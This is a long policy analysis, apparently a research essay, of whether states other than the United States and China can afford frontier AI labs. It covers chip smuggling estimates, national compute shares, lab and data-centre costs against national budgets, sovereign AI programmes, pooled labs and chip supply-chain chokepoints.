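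Customs records depend on accurate declarations. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because exporters breaking American rules have a reason to hide the chips, while importers have little reason to, since Chinese law does not forbid their sale. Chips can also be held up in transit. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips equal roughly half the computing power China had acquired legally or made itself by the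 end of 2025, and counting them noticeably raises China's share of the world total.

### Smuggled chips and rented clouds

Epoch AI's ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which its *Diversion and resale* (2026) tries to estimate from both the selling and buying sides. The seller-side estimate starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It lowers that total for allegations that may be false and raises it for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. The buyer-side estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by each dealer's probable sales. The medians are about 530,000 for the seller-side estimate and 700,000 for the buyer-side estimate.

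Epoch combines them into a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two are not fully independent, because they draw on some of the same cases. The range is wide mostly because detection is so uncertain. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. That figure may well come from Epoch's own count of 466,000 physical chips, so it does not really corroborate Epoch's estimate.

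Smuggling could explain much of the disagreement over China's share. By Epoch's ratios, China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of compute by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 for smuggled chips gives nearly 1.9 million, or about 9 percent of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide. That is close to the 10 percent from customs data. At the top of the range of smuggling estimates, China's share would be about 14 percent, and most of its compute would be smuggled.

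Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allow, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that foreign clouds give China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, and that this will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The table above counts rented chips under the country where they are located and the company that owns them, so none of this capacity appears as Chinese. If the figures for rented and domestic compute are roughly right, Chinese developers have about 50% more compute than China contains, though some of the rented chips are in places where Washington could order the owner to end the contract.

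### A very uneven pair

The American share is five times the Chinese share for clusters and seven times for shipments. The five hyperscalers alone own about fourteen times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined. Published comparisons fall within this range. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated a tenfold gap between the top five developers on each side. The last comparison is more relevant to building models, because a country's total also includes chips used to recommend videos or place advertisements.

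Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put its capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch's analysts studied satellite images of the campus and counted a building as operating once it was structurally complete and its rooftop cooling fans showed the coloured smear that moving blades leave in such images. They estimated the number of chips from reported capacities, which they reduced because only about 76 percent of the server racks in the area are reportedly occupied.

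Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The implied figure for Colossus 2, in the United States, is already more than a million. Two sites can't establish the gap between the countries' total computing power, and China may spread its chips across more sites. But a lab that wants to train on one very large cluster has far fewer options in China.

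China's share of computing power also depends on the unit used. Horinger's computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The data centres OpenAI rents have about 1.1 kilowatts of total power per H100-equivalent, judging by Epoch's estimates. Measuring compute in gigawatts therefore overstates China's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts that share at about 11 percent in gigawatts and about 5 percent in H100-equivalents.

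The gap in new supply is wider than the gap in existing stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range. The gap in real performance is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature. China can still add to its stock by importing, smuggling and renting, but it cannot soon make up the difference with domestic production.

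Chinese labs are some months behind the best American models with perhaps a seventh of the compute, so a country's share of compute does not directly determine the quality of its models. This is a problem for the two-player argument. If 10 percent of the world's compute is enough for China to count as a player, its proponents have to explain why the 18 percent that went to other countries is not enough for anyone else.

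### Is there enough compute elsewhere for a frontier lab?

On paper, the countries outside the United States and China together had about twice as much AI compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and these countries' 18 percent share comes to 3.6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million for research, training and serving its customers.

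The figures in this calculation don't quite match. The 18 percent share covers shipments from 2022 into 2026, but the 20 million total stops at the end of 2025. That total also counts chips sold, whereas OpenAI's 1.7 million are chips running. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and the rest of the world had 2.9 million of them. With a six-month delay, it had 2.2 million. The older location measure leaves only 10 percent for other countries, or 1.2 million to 2 million chips, depending on the delay. The rest of the world therefore had somewhere between a little less than OpenAI's number of chips and a little more than twice that number.

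These chips are spread across dozens of countries, which makes it hard to train a frontier model on them, even though there still seem to be enough for one frontier lab. Europe has about 5 percent of the world's compute by Europe 2031's estimate, most of it in the Nordic countries. That would be about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than OpenAI alone has. The rest are in Asia, the Gulf and the Americas. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and even within one building some sit idle while they wait for others. Chips in Norway and Malaysia can serve customers at the same time, but they would work poorly together on a single training run.

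American companies also own many of these chips. Hyperscalers commonly build data centres abroad, although Epoch's ownership and location figures can't be combined to show how many of the 3.6 million are theirs. Nearly all the chips are already in use, since they are too expensive to leave idle. They run models for local companies, recommendation systems and work for foreign customers, and they must include some of the foreign capacity that Chinese developers rent. A government that wanted to give a national lab a million H100-equivalents would have to outbid those customers or break their contracts.

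Foreign ownership of computing power is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because labs can rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of what was running worldwide at the end of 2025. A lab in Paris or Seoul could in principle rent from the same companies, in Europe or in Texas. It would need a great deal of money, providers with spare capacity, and confidence that the US government would not order those providers to stop, which American labs have had less reason to worry about. The shortage of compute outside the United States and China is therefore partly a shortage of capital and partly a problem of political control.

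Delay also hurts a newcomer, because the leading labs are expanding quickly. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch expected leading labs to roughly quadruple their compute again in 2026 while the world's stock tripled. If both happen and other countries keep their 18 percent of the stock, they will have nearly 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and OpenAI nearly 7 million. Their combined total will then have fallen from about 2.1 times OpenAI's to 1.6 times. Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's total nine months earlier.

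Epoch's list of clusters includes a one-gigawatt campus in France, due in 2028, with Mistral as a user. It might hold 500,000 modern chips, or about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If it opens on time, one of Europe's most ambitious sites will give its tenants less compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That could still be enough to train a good model, as Moonshot and DeepSeek have done with little compute by American standards. It would not be enough to match American labs in the number of experiments they run or customers they serve.

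### What does a host gain?

Many states have settled for hosting data centres. Europe 2031 counts announcements of nearly 24 gigawatts of large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, compared with about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of 2026. It forecasts that Europe will have a little over 5 percent of global capacity in 2031 and the other countries outside the United States and China about 11 percent. These forecasts count Europe's compute by location but start from an ownership database for China, so the regional shares are not strictly comparable. Announcements also require little commitment, and Epoch's list describes its completion dates for many of the largest sites as rough guesses.

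The biggest plan is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is to build and run it with several American companies, and OpenAI is to use a one-gigawatt part called Stargate UAE. The Emirates would control the land, electricity and permits, and could tax the site or insist that some capacity serve local users. But they would depend on the American partners for much of the operation, and on an American licence for the chips. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans up to 500 megawatts and would own what it runs. That would give Saudi Arabia more say over who may use the machines, but the first 18,000 chips and the next generation are to come from Nvidia.

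A host state could seize a foreign data centre in a dispute, and the chips would keep working for a while, but they would lose value quickly. If the world's compute triples in a year, a site that starts with 1 percent of it and receives no new chips will have a third of a percent at the end of that year. The foreign owner would also stop supplying spare parts and software, and the seizure could deter other investors. The host would have no easy alternative supplier. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeds what it can make.

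Host states have some bargaining power before construction starts, because American developers are running short of places to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centres fragile, since grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly constrain construction. A state that can offer a gigawatt of electricity soon may therefore be able to ask for reserved capacity or guaranteed access in return. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would be more reluctant to restrict Europe's access to models if the continent had a meaningful share of the world's compute. This is plausible for compute that Europeans own, but less convincing for a data centre that belongs to Microsoft, unless Microsoft could not easily serve its customers from somewhere else.

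The Gulf's bargaining power also depends on peace, because an American company that fears for its chips in Abu Dhabi can ask for better terms or build in Texas instead. In April, Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the outbreak of war in Iran, would probably not derail the worldwide expansion of compute but could disrupt Gulf investment in it.

Malaysia has had a different experience, as a place where American chips may have ended up serving China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch uses in its smuggling estimate. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites, which include data centres in Malaysia. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. Even if they had all stayed in place, Malaysia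 would still have hosted a Singaporean company's American chips with little say over who rented them. But Malaysia does control enforcement at its own ports and data centres. Washington needs that enforcement for its export controls to work, so it has a reason to listen to Malaysia regardless of how much compute Malaysia owns.

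## Does building a frontier model cost more than a state can pay?

Any rich state could pay for a frontier training run, and many could pay for the data centre it needs. Matching a leading lab's spending year after year is much harder, and no plausible coalition could match the spending of the American technology industry as a whole. The third step of the argument, that the cost exceeds other states' budgets, is therefore true of only some costs. It is easy to confuse the cost of the final training run with that of the experiments before it, the data centre, or everything a lab spends in a year. A final training run costs around half a billion dollars, while one leading lab now spends at a rate of about $70 billion a year.

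### From one training run to a lab's yearly bill

Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The training took 246 million hours on H100 chips, so it cost about $2 per chip-hour. It also used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost only about $26 million at the average American industrial price. Most of the remaining cost is hardware.

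In 2024, Epoch AI studied 45 models that had ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, and found that the cost of the final training run was growing 2.4-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 to chart the most expensive run on record. That record is now about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023, so it has roughly doubled every year. This is a little slower than before, but the slowdown may not be real, because Epoch has cost estimates for only some of the models.

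Before the final training run of a model it releases, a lab pays for tests of competing ideas, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. They compared this share with those of two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. To price the final runs, they estimated how many chip-hours each model needed and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Final runs came to 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and excluding that family lowers it to about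 12 percent.

Three companies are too few to estimate a growth rate for experiments. But if these ratios hold, a government that wants to develop a model would have to spend four to ten times the price of the final training run.

Denain and Wu also looked for signs that followers need fewer experiments, but found them only at MiniMax and not at Z.ai, so they call the evidence inconclusive. Z.ai spent $216 million on rented research compute in the year to June 2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September. Z.ai has since released GLM 5.3, one of the open models that can do a good deal of paid coding work.

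A data centre costs far more than a training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, and a site of that size holds roughly half a million modern chips. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical American site filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. It assumed that the equipment draws 71 percent of its full power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, which leaves about $0.3 billion for maintenance, staff, taxes and water.

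The yearly cost of such a site depends mostly on how long the chips last. Epoch estimates it at $8.5 billion, which includes running costs, the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment, and the return that investors expect. The figure rises to $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

Sites ordered today probably cost somewhat more than $38 billion. Foxconn, a manufacturer, estimates $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, plus $1.3 billion a year for electricity, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given a figure of up to $50 billion, according to the technology news site The Information.

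Actual loans fall in the same range. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt of Google's chips for Anthropic, and $15.2 billion for buildings with room for 1.43 gigawatts. If the loans cover nearly the whole price, chips and buildings together cost about $45 billion per gigawatt.

The largest sites are also growing. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* covers an Epoch study of 500 AI computing clusters, which found that the number of chips was rising 1.6-fold a year and that a leading site could soon cost $200 billion. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of a gigawatt or more, each run by a different company, were due to open in 2026. A state that built one would only match the leaders of 2026.

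Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, give the best view of what a whole lab costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the three months to September 2026, including a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. The quarter's total was nearly twice the $9.7 billion or so that Anthropic expected to spend in all of 2025, as implied by figures Epoch AI took from The Information.

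Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Three years earlier, it spent $433 million on them in a full year. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. The company's president testified that this spending would reach $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

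People who say that frontier AI is beyond any state's means often cite the hyperscalers' capital spending, a much larger number that also covers ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. No single lab has the use of all of it. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the companies' plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, or $720–740 billion in total. In the third quarter the four spent 84 percent more than a year earlier. Even they are stretched, since Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by these four and Oracle was about to exceed their cash from operations.

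### A one-gigawatt lab in four national budgets

Suppose a government wants a lab with its own gigawatt of compute and 2,000 staff, at an average cost of $1 million each. Epoch's figures for Anthropic's revenue per employee imply that the company had two or three thousand staff in May 2026. The assumed cost per person is high for the public sector but modest for leading AI researchers. At Epoch's price for the site, construction plus one year of power and staff would cost about $41 billion. If the cost of the equipment is spread over its working life, the lab would cost about $10.5 billion a year.

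The table compares both sums with what four governments spend. The budget figures, in billions of dollars, are the governments' own for 2025 or 2026, rounded and converted at about late-2025 exchange rates.

| Country | Public spending | Research | Defence | $41 billion as a share of public spending | $10.5 billion as a share of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,800 | 27 | 83 | 2% | 13% |
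| Japan | 740 | 32 | 56 | 6% | 19% |
| South Korea | 500 | 24 | 45 | 8% | 23% |
| Canada | 420 | 11 | 45 | 10% | 23% |
| All four | 3,460 | 94 | 229 | 1% | 5% |

The British figure for public spending includes local government, while the other three are national budgets that leave out most local or provincial spending, so the burden on Japan, South Korea and Canada looks heavier than it would be. Even on these figures, each of the four could pay the yearly cost of $10.5 billion. Taking the money from science would be painful, because it equals about a third of Japan's research budget and nearly all of Canada's. The lab would be large for a defence programme, but not unheard of. If the four shared it equally, each would pay about $2.6 billion a year.

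Electricity would not stop a state from building one site either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts, the upper end of what American AI sites will need by late 2027, would equal about 90 percent of Britain's generation, half of France's and a quarter of Japan's. A one-gigawatt site would therefore need about 3 percent of British generation. Power costs more in Britain and Japan than in the United States, but even at three times the American price, the site's bill would rise by only about $1.2 billion a year.

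At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $70 billion a year, which is 84 percent of Britain's defence spending and a seventh of South Korea's national budget. The four countries together could match that with 2 percent of their public spending, but not for long at the present growth rate. Anthropic's compute alone now costs about $40 billion a year, and two more years of fourfold annual growth would raise that to $640 billion, which Anthropic probably could not pay either.

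The claim that frontier AI is "beyond national budgets" is false for the training run, for the research compute of a follower like Z.ai, and for a gigawatt data centre. It is true for a single middle power trying to match one of the largest American labs from taxes alone. Even all four states in the table combined could not match the hyperscalers together, since $720–740 billion is about as much as Japan's national budget and three times what the four spend on defence. But companies in China, the argument's second player, also have far less than that.

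### Labs with customers and labs without

A defender of the premise can accept these numbers and point out that American labs recover most of their costs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, almost as much as its expenses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. By that rough measure, building one of the world's leading labs has so far used about $10 billion of investors' money, because customers paid for the rest. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated from recent months, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

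A state lab with no customers would have to find the full amount every year and persuade a finance ministry to raise it several-fold each time, in competition with hospitals and pensions. To justify such increases, the state lab would have mostly benchmark scores to show, whereas a private lab growing this fast can show investors its rising revenue.

A lab outside the US and China might also have trouble getting customers. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although their best models are only months behind. Some of that difference must come from lower prices and foreign buyers' distrust, so the lag doesn't account for all of it. Still, a lab in Seoul or Toronto whose model was as good as China's could not count on earning much from it, because buyers could get the best model from an American lab or download a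 cheap one that already exists.

An even bleaker possibility is that AI speeds up its own development and the leader pulls ahead permanently. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company is telling investors that the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Second place might then be worth very little, and a state that spent $41 billion to reach it would have wasted most of the money.

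A lab that starts far behind can catch up in revenue, at least if it has American investors, cloud providers and customers. At the start of 2025, Anthropic earned about $1 billion a year, far less than OpenAI, but it had overtaken OpenAI by the summer of 2026.

Money also doesn't guarantee chips or staff. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter came mainly from compute bought on short contracts, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term deals. To avoid those prices, Anthropic has committed to $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI reports that by May, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent during the year. A government with a budget for one gigawatt that tried to buy now would pay the higher short-term price or wait behind customers with much larger orders.

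Researchers are also scarce. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered some of them very large pay packages in 2025, and few civil services could match those offers. Even so, Epoch still described Meta as trying to catch up in May 2026.

These are serious difficulties, but several concern how states usually spend money more than how much they have. Britain had spent about £40 billion on the HS2 railway by the spring of 2025, years before the first train was due to run. That is more than the example lab would cost in its first year. At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA received more than 4 percent of the American federal budget. The same share of British public spending would be $72 billion, about what Anthropic spends in a year. Neither project had to recover its costs from customers, and armies are not expected to either. A government that regarded a frontier lab as part of national security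 could fund it the same way, though it would have to explain why this was a better use of the money than more submarines.

Governments can also borrow. In the loan for Anthropic's chips, investors wanted 8.5 percent interest on the part that relied on Anthropic and the chips. They accepted 5.75 percent on most of the rest, which will be repaid sooner and which the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover in part if Anthropic stops paying. The loan was for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when it earned less than $9 billion a year. A rich state could give a national lab's lenders the same kind of guarantee, and the interest would probably be lower. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the lab failed, but the state would not need $38 billion in cash.

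Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, are larger still. Norway's holds about $2 trillion, so a gigawatt would cost about 2 percent of that, and Saudi Arabia's holds close to $1 trillion. These funds exist to earn a return, however, and Norway's invests only abroad. Capital is available in the middle powers, but so far its owners have preferred investing in American labs to starting their own, because they expect higher returns there. Singapore's and Qatar's funds bought shares in Anthropic in 2025, as did an Ontario teachers' pension fund. SoftBank, a Tokyo investment company, had put about $30 billion into OpenAI by the end of that year, which is most of the price of a gigawatt.

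### What governments have committed so far

The best count of public programmes is the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists government-backed projects outside the United States and China that build computing, models or datasets to depend less on foreign suppliers. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) presents version 2.0, which runs to mid-2026 and contains 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union, up from one project in January 2023. The 67 countries produce most of the world's output outside the United States and China, so hardly any large economy has ignored the problem.

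Most countries' efforts are limited. Two-fifths of the countries have only one project. Ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects, and India has the most, with eleven. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes in computing, models and data at once. Four-fifths of the projects added in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure.

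The number of projects is also a poor measure of spending. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts an infrastructure project if the government contributes at least $2 million, and a model or data project if it contributes at least $250,000. CNAS set these limits low so as not to mistake a poor country's small budget for a lack of ambition. But it would take 19,000 contributions of $2 million to pay for one gigawatt data centre. The index also includes projects that governments have formally announced but may never build, and CNAS warns that its funding figures are hard to compare between countries.

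About 40 percent of the model projects in version 2.0 train a model from scratch, and the rest adapt a foreign one. All the models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026), who helped compile the index, names Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as the countries whose own models are aimed at the frontier. Of the 50 language-model projects he counted in an earlier edition, 43 had released their weights or promised to. This is reasonable for a publicly funded model and lets other countries build on the work, but it makes it harder for these projects to earn back their costs as American labs do.

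South Korea has committed more than most states. Its 2026 budget set aside about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, three times as much as the year before. The money is for chips, research, training and the use of AI in industry, so only part of it could go to a frontier model. Even all of it would buy less than a fifth of a one-gigawatt site. The government has also planned a five-year fund of 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) in public and private money for AI, semiconductors and other strategic industries. If a large part of that went to one lab, South Korea could afford the example in the table by itself.

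The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The name is misleading, since all five together would have about as many chips as a single one-gigawatt site. At Epoch's price, €20 billion pays for about 0.6 gigawatts, so the plan also needs private money. Spreading the chips over five sites makes sense for giving many European companies and universities access to compute, but it is a poor way to train one very large model.

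Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion over five years, mostly for new data centres and public supercomputers, with up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. The total is about US$1.4 billion, or 4 percent of the price of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. The programme would supply researchers and start-ups with compute, but it was not designed to produce a frontier model.

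These commitments are all far below what the governments could afford, which weakens the claim that cost keeps them from building frontier models. The low spending also makes it less likely that they are about to start. Officials may well have judged that a national frontier lab would be a bad investment even at a price they could pay.

### Pooling the money

Countries could each pay less by sharing a lab. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training together, in partnership with companies. The proposal is a response to rising costs. GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and another increase of that size would be possible by 2030, but it would need about five gigawatts, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield concludes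 that this would price all but the richest companies and states out of frontier training.

At Epoch's price, five gigawatts would cost $190 billion to build. The four countries in the table could pay that over four years with about 1.4 percent of their public spending, even without the United States.

Belfield wants the allies to start with a pilot project, raise investment gradually as results come in, bring in the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. But the case for it is much weaker if models stop improving with more compute, if electricity is hard to concentrate in one place, or if better algorithms or methods for training across several sites make a giant facility unnecessary. Belfield also expects such institutions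 to take years or decades to build. If the leading labs quadrupled their compute every year during five years of negotiation, a project designed to match them at the start would have about a thousandth of their compute at the end.

The European versions usually take CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2024 that a "CERN for AI" would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, which is close to the yearly cost of the example lab. CERN spends less than $2 billion a year, so members would have to agree to a budget several times larger for a machine that goes out of date much faster. The Commission has also compared its gigafactories to CERN, but five sites chosen by competition look more like the usual European way of dividing money among members. Brookings' plan to pool training runs is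 less ambitious.

Members would also have to settle who may use the finished model, who decides whether to release it, and which country houses the weights. A government that has paid a quarter of the bill will want guarantees that it won't be cut off if it falls out with a partner, the same worry that led it to want a lab. ITER, the international fusion reactor in southern France, shows how long a joint project can take when every member wants to make some of the parts. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034.

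Belfield's plan has another drawback for a state that wants independence. Allies' main reason to join is access to advanced chips, and the United States, as leader of the project, would have a lot of influence over the terms. A joint lab without the United States would avoid that arrangement, but it would still need to buy most of its chips from American companies, and the American government could refuse to license the sale however many states had helped fund the lab.

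## Does designing the chips matter more than making them?

The fourth step of the argument is that the United States and China control chip design, and through it other states' supply of AI chips. American companies design most of these chips, but neither country can make the best ones alone. Making them requires Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, a Taiwanese factory and usually Korean memory, most of which are harder to replace than the design. A proponent can reply that American law also applies to those foreign suppliers, and much of the evidence supports this.

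### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia's B300, a leading AI chip, starts as code that describes its circuits. Design software turns the code into a layout of about 200 billion transistors and checks it for errors. Three companies had about three-quarters of the market for this software in 2024: Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but grew out of an American firm. Many AI servers also depend on Arm, a British company, because the ordinary processors working beside the AI chips use its instruction set. Arm is easier to do without than the design software, since Intel and AMD sell processors that use a rival instruction set. It is also mostly owned by SoftBank, a Japanese company.

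The layout then goes to TSMC in Taiwan, which had about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking business in 2025. TSMC coats silicon wafers with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and prints the finest parts of the pattern with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. As Chatham House notes, ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines. Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the photoresist for advanced chips. Many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers come from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

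The B300 also carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, a packaging technique called CoWoS. Chmura, an American consultancy, calculates that Taiwan supplied 94 percent of US imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, as of January 2026.

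| Step | Main suppliers | Headquarters | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | Several, at some cost in performance |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Weak for the most advanced chips |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | None |
| Advanced photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japan | Few, and slow to approve |
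| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung and Intel, for a small part |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | One another, when they have stock |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Limited |

EUV lithography is the only step with no substitute. TSMC is nearly as hard to replace, because Samsung and Intel could take over only a fraction of its advanced work within a few years. Memory buyers could in principle switch between the three suppliers, but all three have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

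The scarcest step also changes quickly. In late 2024, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded it, and by the end of 2025 memory had become the main constraint. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. On Epoch's figures, they spent roughly $30 billion on memory in 2025, most of it in South Korea. They used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafers, so in the short run they could get more by outbidding phone makers. A government that had built its strategy around packaging in 2024 would have lost much of that advantage within a year.

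Huawei's difficulties suggest that making chips is harder than designing them. Huawei designs its own AI chips, but Chinese factories have no EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. China therefore has the design skills mentioned in the fourth step, but not the control over chips that is supposed to follow from them. The United States has much more control, but only part of it comes from Nvidia's designs.

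### When does a supplier give its government power?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the standard account in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of finance, data and production tend to run through a few hubs. A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it or to cut others off, but only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and institutions able to use that authority.

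One of their examples is Swift, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use for international payments. Under heavy American pressure, the European Union made Swift disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012. In 2018 the United States abandoned its nuclear agreement with Iran and demanded that Swift disconnect Iranian banks again. The EU wanted to preserve trade with Iran, but Swift suspended the banks anyway, because American sanctions threatened the company and the banks that own it. Washington had more power over Swift than the EU did, even though Swift is based in Europe.

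*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a Cambridge University study, applies a similar distinction to AI. It divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and records where each element's suppliers are headquartered and where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of the activities takes place in the country. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with its own firms supplying one element and four located on its territory. A government can tax or inspect a factory at home, and it may be able to regulate a company headquartered there, but Liu and Turobov say that neither connection alone establishes control.

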